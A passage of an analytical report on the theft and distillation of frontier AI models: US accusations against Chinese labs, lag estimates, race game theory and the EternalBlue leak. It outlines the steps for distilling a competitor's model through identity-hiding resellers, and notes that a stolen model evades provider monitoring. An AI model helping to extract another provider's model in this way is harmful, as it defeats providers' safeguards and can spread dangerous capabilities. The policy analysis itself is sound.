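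The value of a stolen insight can be estimated in months of normal progress. According to a figure cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better methods halved the computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. If a stolen insight cuts the requirement to a third, that equals log₂ 3, or about 1.585, halvings, which would normally take 1.585 × 8, or about 12.7, months. The thief has therefore gained about a year of progress in methods.

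The gain in overall capability is smaller, because frontier developers also increase their computing power about fivefold each year. Better methods multiply the effect of that power by about 2.8 a year, for a combined increase of about 14 times. At that rate, cutting the computing power needed to a third equals only about five months of progress (12 × ln 3 ÷ ln 14). That would still be enough for the rival in the example to catch up, if it did not already know the insight. A rival that cannot get more chips gains closer to a full year, because better methods are its main way to improve.

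The rival benefits only once it has trained a model using the insight, which may take months. The eight-month figure is also an average over many discoveries, so a thief might have to steal several to save two-thirds of the computing power. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues did not estimate the value of any particular theft, which would depend heavily on how soon the rival would have found the method on its own.

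### How distillation works

AI companies routinely use distillation to make small, cheap versions of their own models. A company that wants to distil a competitor's model typically goes through these steps:

1. It gets access to the stronger model, called the teacher. If the developer does not sell to its country, it can go through resellers that hide who is asking.
2. It sends the teacher a large number of questions and tasks that cover the skills it wants.
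3. It saves the answers, along with any reasoning that the teacher writes out.
4. It discards poor answers and puts the rest into a suitable form, often with the help of another model.
5. It trains its own model, called the student, to give the saved answers to the same questions. The student then tends to answer new questions in a similar way.

The developer can also have the teacher grade the student's own attempts and train the student to earn better grades.

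Distillation can greatly improve a small model. DeepSeek trained one on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, and the small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A distiller may need fewer examples if it chooses them well. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes this and other projects, drawing on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents.

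Anthropic said in an October post, quoted by The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, that the teacher's reasoning is the most valuable material. The reasoning shows the student how to reach an answer, which it can't learn as easily from the answer alone. Developers teach models to reason through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches to a problem and learns from the ones that succeed. Hindustan Times reports that American companies now use more than half their computing power for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A distiller can avoid some of that computation, so distillation has probably become more worthwhile.

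A student model can also gain abilities that the distiller did not ask about, because better reasoning helps with almost every task. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that, in the company's own experiments, a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the collected answers contained little about those subjects.

But distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power, according to The Straits Times. The collected answers also become less valuable when there is a better model to copy. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the Chinese company MiniMax was collecting answers from one of Anthropic's models when Anthropic released a newer one. Within 24 hours, MiniMax had redirected nearly half its requests to the new model.

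### The accusations against Chinese companies

American companies and officials made several accusations in 2026. According to TechInformed, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives on 12 February that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on the abilities that OpenAI and other American companies had developed. On 23 February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges (requests and the model's responses) with its Claude models.

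In April, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote in a memo that foreign actors were using tens of thousands of accounts to copy American models. He said the copies matched the originals on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. This doesn't mean the copies were as good, because a model can do well on a few tests and still be much worse at other work. The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI* notes that Kratsios did not name any Chinese models.

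The US government made its most detailed accusation in September, in a joint advisory from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI, titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from versions of Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. They said the companies had done this in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness.

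The NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the core of the companies' strategy for developing AI, and said it gave them "significantly shorter AI development timelines" and lower training costs. The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it left out the true cost of the data obtained through distillation.

Some of the dates in the agencies' account of DeepSeek are inconsistent. The agencies said that DeepSeek had distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. The list includes GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that September. But DeepSeek had released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month. The newer American models could have helped only with later versions, such as V3.2 in December 2025. DeepSeek may well have distilled American models earlier too, but most of the models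 on the list came out too late to have helped train V3 or R1, the releases that first made the company famous.

Anthropic published new counts the same month:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
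| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges, but they cover periods too different in length to rank the companies by total. DeepSeek's total is less than a tenth of Alibaba's, though its daily rate was about half of Alibaba's. The counts also include exchanges that weren't used to collect answers for training. Zhipu, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

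Only Anthropic can check these figures against its records, and it has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its models. It also wants the US government to restrict chip sales to China, and argued in February that distillation made those restrictions more necessary. Even if its counts of what the companies collected are accurate, they don't measure how much the companies' models improved.

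Several leading Chinese AI companies deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's accusations in October. In July, US officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. A US official told Reuters that the regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

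People also disagree about whether distillation is theft. The Straits Times says that it is not illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' answers to build competing ones. Anthropic says that the resellers used false identities and stolen credit cards, which would be fraud whether or not distillation is legal. Hindustan Times reports that few Chinese researchers think training on American models is wrong, because American companies built their own models on text they took freely from the internet. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who said it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries. That was about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, according to Fortune (2026).

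### How far Chinese models trail

If distillation greatly shortens development, Chinese models should be closer to the frontier than their developers' chips and skills would otherwise allow. The best evidence of how close they are comes from measurements of open-weight models, because Chinese companies publish the weights of most of their best models.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmark results into one index and uses it to measure how far open-weight models lag behind the leading models. For each day, it finds the most recent date when the leading model at the time was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model, and counts the time between the two dates as the lag. The lag averaged three months from January 2023 to October 2025 and four months from January to late May 2026. The later figure rises to six months if the open-weight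 model must score higher than the older leader, rather than just close enough that chance could explain the difference.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true lag may be longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder at improving scores on public ones. Also, leading American companies do not always release their best models. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) adds that a single number does not show which abilities the open models have matched.

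Most newer estimates put the gap at four to seven months. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports figures from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the institute's later findings, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares Chinese models directly with American ones.

| Who made or reported the estimate | What it covers | Period | Lag |
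|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Many abilities | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Many abilities | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Cyber tasks | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Cyber tasks | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task a model can complete | To September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber tasks | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
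| 80,000 Hours | Dozens of tests | Late 2026 | 6.5 months |

The UK institute found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was level with American models released four to seven months earlier. According to The Cipher Brief, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, went further and said it was as good as the models then available from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### How much of the progress comes from distillation

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up as far as they have. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

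The lag does not settle the dispute. It grew slightly on Epoch AI's index, even though Anthropic's counts of distillation rose sharply, but it shrank on the UK institute's cyber tasks. One would also expect a steady lag if distillation worked well, because a distiller has to wait for a new American model to come out, then collect its answers and train on them. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Chinese equivalents of new American models usually arrive four to six months later.

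China's shortage of chips is better evidence that something is helping its developers. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, so a lag of about six months is surprisingly short. But distillation is only one possible explanation. More than half of the top-tier researchers who present papers at the main global AI conference are of Chinese origin, and DeepSeek is known for methods that get more out of each chip. Chinese companies have also rented advanced chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia.

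Hindustan Times puts the current lag at three to six months. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, has estimated that it could almost double without distillation. This is one expert's judgement, but it fits what Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told staff in July 2026. He said the company would not distil other companies' models, and acknowledged that this decision was causing it to fall behind. He had no obvious reason to exaggerate, although a company that stops distilling while its competitors continue may fall behind for other reasons too.

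Recent restrictions could provide a better test of how much distillation matters. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic said in October its new safeguards had cut the data distillers collected from Claude by 90 to 99 percent. If distillation matters as much as US officials believe, Chinese models should fall further behind over the following months. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the lag could grow to nine months. But the US government was also making it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad, and Zhipu had reportedly delayed releases for lack of them, so a longer lag would not show which restriction had caused it.

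Distillation probably saves Chinese developers a few months, and they have to keep collecting answers to stay that close. It has not brought them level with the frontier and is unlikely to take them past it. According to a Chinese news outlet's paraphrase, Zhang told his staff that distillation would at best keep closing the gap and that it would be difficult to truly surpass the American models. He may also have wanted to avoid angering the White House, as The Information reported.

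### What East Germany gained from industrial spying

In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) measured the effect of stolen technology on a whole country, East Germany. They matched the information that East German informants in the West supplied from 1970 to 1989 to industries, and compared it with changes in the productivity gap between West and East Germany. They used total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. If the spying helped, East Germany should have caught up more in industries it received more information about.

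Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without industrial espionage, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. For example, if East German productivity was half the West German level with spying, it would have been about 43 percent without it. Over 20 years, that is a gain of about 0.7 percent a year. This is a large gain for a spy service to produce, but East Germany still remained far behind.

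A few high-quality pieces of information produced most of the gain, and industries that were already close to the West German level benefited most. Those industries probably had the engineers and equipment to use what the spies sent. Chinese AI companies are in a similar position because they are only months behind and have skilled researchers. The finding about quality also suggests that one important insight could help them more than many ordinary documents.

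The estimate has some weaknesses. Productivity figures from a communist economy are hard to compare with Western ones, although BSE Focus' *The benefits of industrial espionage* reports similar results with a simpler measure, output per worker. The size of the effect also changed between versions of the research. In an earlier one, the average productivity gap would have been 9.5 percent bigger without spying. Some of the improvement might have happened anyway if the government sent its spies after industries it was already building up.

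Theft may also have displaced research at home. ITIF (2022), an American technology policy institute, notes in a commentary on the study that espionage gave countries that struggled to pay for research a cheaper but riskier route to innovation, and that it produced fewer breakthroughs than direct research. A government that relies on stolen designs has less reason to pay for its own, and engineers who spend their time copying get less practice at inventing. The New Zealand Initiative's *The economics of cheating* compares this to a pupil who copies exam answers and never learns the subject. But East Germany's weak economy also hurt its research, so spying may not be why it made fewer breakthroughs.

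The Soviet Union had a similar problem with computer chips. AI Under Heaven retells a story from Chris Miller's *Chip War* in which a Soviet official gave engineers a smuggled American chip and told them to copy it exactly. Miller argues that this policy kept the country permanently in second place, because the Americans had moved on to newer chips by the time a copy was ready. Some Chinese AI companies may be making a similar choice. A former ByteDance researcher said that a shortage of chips and good data had led some of them to distil Claude instead of building the systems they would need to do the work themselves.

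## How theft changes what rivals do

A rival that steals an AI model or a training method may gain a few months on the leader. The effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on how both sides respond, and too few thefts are known to measure this directly. Researchers have therefore studied races with game theory, in which each competitor chooses its best action given what the others are doing. These game-theory models can show how a theft might raise or lower the danger, but the results depend heavily on the assumptions.

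### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which several teams race to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

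A team values building a working AI at 1 and a disaster at 0, no matter who causes the disaster. If a rival builds a working AI first, the team gets 1 − e, where e, called enmity, measures how much the team minds losing. The team doesn't care who wins if e = 0, and sees a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Now suppose that there are two teams, that each knows the other's capability, and that the leader is ahead by D. The leader then chooses s = D/e if D is smaller than e, and full safety otherwise. Armstrong and colleagues give only a brief reason for this, but the steps are short:

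1. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only with a safety level below s − D, because it has to make up for its lower capability by taking fewer precautions.
2. A follower that wins this way gets a payoff of almost s − D, which is its chance of avoiding a disaster.
3. A follower that lets the leader win expects s × (1 − e).
4. The follower therefore competes if s − D is greater than s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

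The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of D/e. The follower chooses (1 − e) × D/e, which gives both teams the same score, and the leader wins the tie. If the leader took any more precautions, it would lose. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) obtained the same two formulas as a special case of a more general model.

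### A theft in the model

Suppose e is 0.8 and the leader is ahead by 0.4. The leader chooses s = 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If a theft cuts the lead to 0.2, the leader chooses s = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises to 75 percent.

The leader cuts its precautions because it knows about the theft. If it doesn't know, it keeps its safety level at 0.5, and the thief can win by setting its own just under 0.3. Copying a secret leaves the original in place, so an unnoticed theft may be the more realistic case.

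| Situation | Lead | e | Winner and its safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the theft | 0.4 | 0.8 | Leader, 0.5 | 50% |
| Both sides know about the theft | 0.2 | 0.8 | Leader, 0.25 | 75% |
| Only the thief knows | 0.2 | 0.8 | Thief, just under 0.3 | Just over 70% |
| Both know, and the theft also halves e | 0.2 | 0.4 | Leader, 0.5 | 50% |

In this model, a thief ends up worse off if its victim discovers the theft. The thief still loses the race, and the leader's AI becomes more likely to cause a disaster, so the thief's expected payoff falls from 0.1 to 0.05. If the theft stays secret, the payoff rises to almost 0.3. A rational thief would therefore steal only if it expected the theft to stay secret, or if it wanted the secret for something other than the race.

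Enmity matters as much as the lead. If enmity (e) were 0.2 throughout, the leader would take full precautions both before and after the theft, because even a lead of 0.2 would keep the follower from competing.

These results depend on strong assumptions. In the model, the race has one finish line and one winner, and a team with a slightly lower score has no chance of winning. Giving up precautions always increases a team's speed, at a fixed rate. Teams have no other reason to be careful, such as laws or customers who want a reliable product. Only the winner can cause a disaster. The model's units are also arbitrary. We don't know how many months a lead of 0.4 represents, so we can't use the model to turn a four-month lead into a probability of disaster.

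Emery-Xu and colleagues relax the assumption that the higher score always wins. In their model a number m, which they call decisiveness, determines how much a small advantage improves a state's chances. When m is low, luck matters a lot. Applying their equations to the same theft, with e still at 0.8 and both sides aware of it, gives a smaller effect:

| Decisiveness | Chance of winning with a score 0.2 higher | Disaster risk before the theft | Disaster risk after the theft |
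|---|---|---|---|
| No luck | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| m = 10 | 88% | 56% | 70% |
| m = 5 | 73% | 39% | 47% |

The theft still makes a disaster more likely, but each side gains less by cutting corners when luck plays a large part in the race. An AI race could depend on luck a lot or only a little. Developers who are scaling up a proven method may know fairly well how much progress extra effort will bring, whereas those who still need a new idea do not.

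In another extension, Emery-Xu and colleagues considered races in which the loser's carelessness can also contribute to a disaster. Both sides then spend less on safety, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. This makes theft look worse, because a country that steals an AI model may well run it even if it never overtakes the owner. Two organisations could then make a dangerous mistake instead of one.

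### What spies learn about a rival's progress

Spies can also change a race just by reporting how far a rival has got, even if they bring home nothing that engineers can use. Armstrong and colleagues compared three cases: teams know nobody's capability, including their own; each team knows only its own; or everyone knows everyone's. They assumed that each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is large, differences in capability tend to outweigh anything a team could gain by taking fewer precautions.

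For two teams and e = 0.8, their formulas give these average chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Skill matters less (µ = 0.8) | Skill matters more (µ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 70% | 27% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 35% |

In both columns, disaster is least likely when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team in that position can't tell whether cutting corners on safety would win it the race or only make a disaster more likely. Whether it is safer for teams to know their rivals' capabilities or only their own depends on µ and e. When teams know all the capabilities, the danger comes from close races. When teams know only their own, a team takes large risks only if it is weak, and it can then win only if the other team is weak too, which becomes rare as µ grows.

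Comparing the three cases suggests that a spy's report can lead the side that is ahead to relax or to hurry, depending on how close its rival turns out to be. The averages in the table combine both effects. None of the cases matches espionage exactly, because in espionage one side usually knows more than the other.

Luck also changes this result. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only in very decisive races, where luck matters little. In one of their simulations, with e at 0.9, public knowledge became riskier at m = 6, where a competitor with a score 0.2 higher wins about 77 percent of the time. Below that, public knowledge was safer on average, because it stopped weak competitors from gambling and no longer pushed closely matched ones to abandon most of their precautions.

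Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the argument with Cold War cases. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. In 1961 the United States, which had 40 of them, learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think an honest Soviet account might have prevented the US build-up. The wrong estimate may have started it, but the United States had more than 1,000 such missiles by 1965, so most of the build-up came after it knew the truth.

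A well-placed spy in Germany might similarly have removed one of the main reasons for the American atomic bomb project. Albert Einstein, whose warnings had encouraged the project, later wrote that he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail to build a bomb. Yet Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner whom Emery-Xu and colleagues cite, noted that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

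In other cases secrecy seems to have kept rivals from reacting. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race with its neighbours, though they might have been unable to respond even if they had known. By contrast, the United States gave its satellite programme a low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, then put its own satellite into orbit four months later.

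Letting rivals see more of each other's work could also help them hold back. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two profit-seeking AI companies would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, each company can race, pause or choose any speed in between, and respond to what the other does. If a company can hide its newest models for a while, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes it more tempting to break an arrangement to go slowly. Spying that revealed such cheating sooner would make it less attractive.

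The same information therefore tends to be more dangerous when rivals are racing to reach a single goal first than when they are trying to restrain each other.

### When a smaller gap is safer

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader always takes fewer precautions when its lead shrinks, unless the lead is still large enough for it to take full precautions. But Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that letting the weaker side catch up can reduce the danger.

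In their model, two states learn about a technology over time. In each round, a state can deploy the technology, deploy a less powerful version that it understands well, or wait until it understands more. A state that reaches the highest of three levels of knowledge can deploy the technology without risk. The state that is behind can at first deploy only a basic version that it doesn't fully understand, and in one example each attempt has an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster. If it catches up with the leader, it can deploy something equally powerful with a 1 percent risk.

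What happens next depends on how much the states mind losing and how likely the basic version is to win. If they mind a lot and the basic version is likely to win, the state that is behind gambles on it, so the world is safer once that state has caught up. If they mind less, or the basic version has little chance of winning, the state that is behind deploys only after catching up, so a narrower gap raises the risk. If they mind very little and the basic version is very unlikely to win, neither state deploys anything until it is safe.

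A theft would therefore be most likely to help when a bitter rival is close enough to gamble but still too far behind to be careful. It would be most likely to do harm when it gave a weak rival its first real chance to compete. Stafford and colleagues raise the possibility that, if great powers could no longer keep secrets, bitter rivals might take fewer risks once they were level, but others that had been too weak to compete would join in.

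But in Stafford and colleagues' model, catching up means understanding the technology, which makes it safer to use. A rival that steals the weights may get the powerful version without the test results or the people who know how it fails. In that case, it would probably run a larger risk than the 1 percent in the example. A rival that also stole the owner's safety research would be closer to the case they describe.

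The key quantity in Fudenberg and Koh's model is how far the most capable AI is ahead of safety research. A theft doesn't directly change this gap, because copying the most capable AI doesn't improve it, but it can change how the companies behave. Under what Fudenberg and Koh call the pacing strategy, the follower races at full speed until it catches up with the leader. The leader gets a certain distance ahead of safety research, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. Once the companies are level, both pause, unless AI is already too far ahead of safety research. A theft could bring them level sooner, and so end the follower's racing sooner.

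The companies follow that strategy only if a disaster is likely enough to threaten their own profits. When the risk is low, both race no matter how close they are. When it is intermediate, either racing or pacing can persist, depending on what each company expects the other to do. When it is high, racing no longer makes sense for them. Faster progress in safety research also makes pacing easier to sustain. But the companies in the model lose only their profits in a disaster, so they might accept a risk that is far too high for everybody else.

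All of these results describe competitors who calculate correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how 338 people actually behave. Participants played in pairs and chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also earned more immediately, but they raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback. The maximum chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

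Neither of the two effects the researchers had planned to test appeared. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. In a further analysis, players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. Players who were ahead also tended to make safer choices. If both players had just played safe, each extra step a player was ahead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. That result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

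If sides that are ahead do take more care and sides that are behind take more risks, a theft would make the victim less careful and the thief more careful, because the victim would lose its lead and the thief would no longer be desperate to catch up. The thief's own conduct might matter more, because players tended to respond to unsafe choices by making unsafe choices themselves. But the players couldn't steal anything, and they risked only their own winnings.

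### How real rivals might respond

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose memo had warned OpenAI's board about Chinese espionage, argued in a 2024 essay that the United States should protect its lead because a secure lead would give it time to make advanced AI safe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that racing would leave less time for alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. It also warns that officials might accept a risk of more than 10 percent of losing control of AI if they thought falling behind was unacceptable.

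In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, a foreign power steals the weights of an AI model called Agent-2. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), this sets off a rush to copy the model and run it on a larger scale instead of inventing new safeguards, and the small remaining safety margin disappears. The scenario illustrates how a theft could erode safety, but it is not evidence that real governments would behave this way, because Kokotajlo and colleagues decided both that the theft would succeed and how everyone would react.

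A lead also improves safety only if the leader uses the extra time for safety work, and a company could use it to extend its lead instead. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into three parts: companies value early profits more than later ones, they bear only part of the harm from a disaster, and they compete with each other. Theft mainly affects the third part, so a company with perfect security might still hurry because of the other two.

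Theft may also shorten a lead by less than it seems to, because a rival has other ways to catch up. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models several routes to a comparable AI model at once, including independent development, theft, distillation and foreign releases. If the routes are independent and each has a constant chance of success over time, their rates add. Suppose a rival would need an average of one year without theft, and two years if theft were its only route. The combined rate is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 successes a year, so the rival needs an average of 1/1.5 years, or eight months. Perfect security against theft would therefore delay the rival by an average of four months.

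Fear of theft might make a leading company move faster even before anyone has stolen anything, because a company that expects to lose its lead soon has a reason to use it while it lasts. Stafford and colleagues suggest that states with a temporary advantage would take greater risks for this reason if secrets became impossible to keep. But racing ahead is a poor defence against a thief, who can copy the new model as well as the old one. In *Against racing to AGI*, a paper on the race to build AI that matches people at most mental work, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note that even operations less ambitious than stealing weights could eliminate much of a leader's lead. They also doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage, so they think racing is somewhat less beneficial. A company that agrees would do better to spend the money it would have used for racing on security, perhaps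 with the help of its own AI models.

A victim that discovers a theft may also retaliate. Known responses to AI theft have so far been arrests, sanctions and public accusations, which punish a rival without speeding up the victim's own research. A frightened government could go further and speed up its own programme, as the United States did in 1950, when Klaus Fuchs's confession helped to bring forward preparations for producing the hydrogen bomb. It could also try to sabotage the thief's data centres. The thief might not know whether the sabotage was punishment or the start of a larger attack, and might attack in return.

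The threat of retaliation might also prevent some thefts. *AI Security Priorities* ranked the most important tasks in AI security with help from more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other organisations. A national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems came first. Fudenberg and Koh also cite proposals to use the threat of sabotage to hold the United States and China to an agreement on AI. Both ideas depend on the victim finding out who was responsible. Deterrence is therefore weakest against a skilled intelligence service that copies a model without leaving a trace, and such a service also has the most to gain.

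Theft could calm a race by making winning less rewarding. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives a country that loses safely a payoff of 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. If the loser can soon copy the winner's AI, W is small and neither side has much reason to take risks to come first. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, this is the case where theft halves both e and the lead, and the risk of disaster stays at 50 percent.

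A company that expects competitors to copy its work might invest less in new models because it would earn less from them, which would slow the race down. Or it might release each model sooner, because it would have only a few months to profit before the copies appeared, and that would leave less time for testing. Governments might care more about military uses than profits, and even a short advantage could matter a lot to them, for example if they wanted to use a new model to break into a rival's networks.

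Some defend theft on the grounds that it makes rivals equal, and that equals leave each other alone. They argue that if only one country has a powerful weapon, it can threaten others without fearing retaliation in kind, and its rivals will take risks to end its monopoly. Once both sides have the weapon, each has a reason to be cautious. Theodore Hall spied for Moscow at Los Alamos for this reason.

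Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since the Soviet Union tested its first one in 1949, as Hall would have hoped. But the United States had not used one during the previous four years either, when it had a monopoly. The arms race also continued after the Soviet Union got the bomb, and the American arsenal grew enormously during the 1950s. Early-warning systems on both sides gave false alarms, and Stafford and colleagues point out that these brought the world close to nuclear war several times.

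The argument is weaker for AI. A country with a few dozen bombs can deter an attack for decades, even if its enemy has newer ones. A stolen model soon goes out of date, so a thief that couldn't improve it would have to keep stealing to keep up, and parity that lasts only a few months gives neither government much reason to change its plans. The model might also give its owner no reliable way to retaliate, and fear of retaliation is what makes nuclear rivals careful.

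A leader that wants the benefits of parity can also share knowledge with its rival openly. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and its rival agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that states don't divert it to weapons. When the rewards of being first are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the two states is neither too large nor too small. Theft can ruin the bargain, because a state that has already taken the discoveries has less reason to promise anything in return.

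## What happens when the thief is not a rival state

A stolen secret can also do harm without starting an arms race. The thief may sell or publish it, and whoever gets it may want to use it in an attack rather than catch up with its owner. This happened in 2017 with hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA).

### The NSA's hacking tools

A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers appeared in August 2016 and tried to auction tools it had obtained from the NSA. It attracted few bids, and on 14 April 2017 it published a large set of the tools for free. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files. It let an attacker take over a computer across a network without anyone clicking on a link.

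Nobody has publicly proved who the Shadow Brokers were or how they got the tools. Two people who had worked for the NSA later pleaded guilty to keeping secret material at home, but prosecutors charged neither with supplying the group.

Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw on 14 March, a month before the tools appeared, reportedly after a warning from the NSA. Many organisations had not installed the fix when the attacks began.

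| | WannaCry | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|
| Began | 12 May 2017 | 27 June 2017 |
| Time since Microsoft's fix | 59 days | 105 days |
| How it spread | EternalBlue | A tampered update to Ukrainian accounting software, then EternalBlue, a second NSA tool and stolen passwords |
| Victims | More than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries | Mainly Ukraine, but also multinationals such as Maersk and Merck |
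| Whom the US and British governments blamed | North Korea | Russia's military |
| Estimates of the damage | From hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion | More than $10 billion |

WannaCry encrypted its victims' files and demanded a ransom. It disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that ran hospitals and other services for England's National Health Service, which had to cancel about 19,000 appointments. A security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, stopped most of the spread within hours by registering a web address that the program checked before it ran. NotPetya also displayed a ransom demand, but victims who paid could not get their files back. North Korea denied responsibility for WannaCry, and Russia denied responsibility for NotPetya.

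So two states did the most damage with the stolen tools, although neither is known to have stolen them. Criminals also used EternalBlue, mostly to mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. The security company Symantec later found that a Chinese group had been using versions of NSA tools since March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers announced themselves. The group may have copied the tools from an attack it had observed.

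The theft accounts for only part of the damage. NotPetya took passwords from infected computers and used them to reach others that already had Microsoft's fix, so it would have done serious harm without EternalBlue. WannaCry relied much more on EternalBlue. Neither attack depended on an arms race, and the United States and Britain responded with public accusations, criminal charges and sanctions.

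### A model on the thief's own computers

Microsoft repaired the flaw that EternalBlue exploited, which made the tool useless against every computer with the fix. A stolen AI model is harder to defend against because it can search for new flaws after people have repaired the old ones.

A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse. Anthropic discovered the Chinese spying campaign of September 2025 because the hackers were using Claude through Anthropic's service. If they had been running a stolen copy, Anthropic could not have seen what they were doing or banned their accounts.

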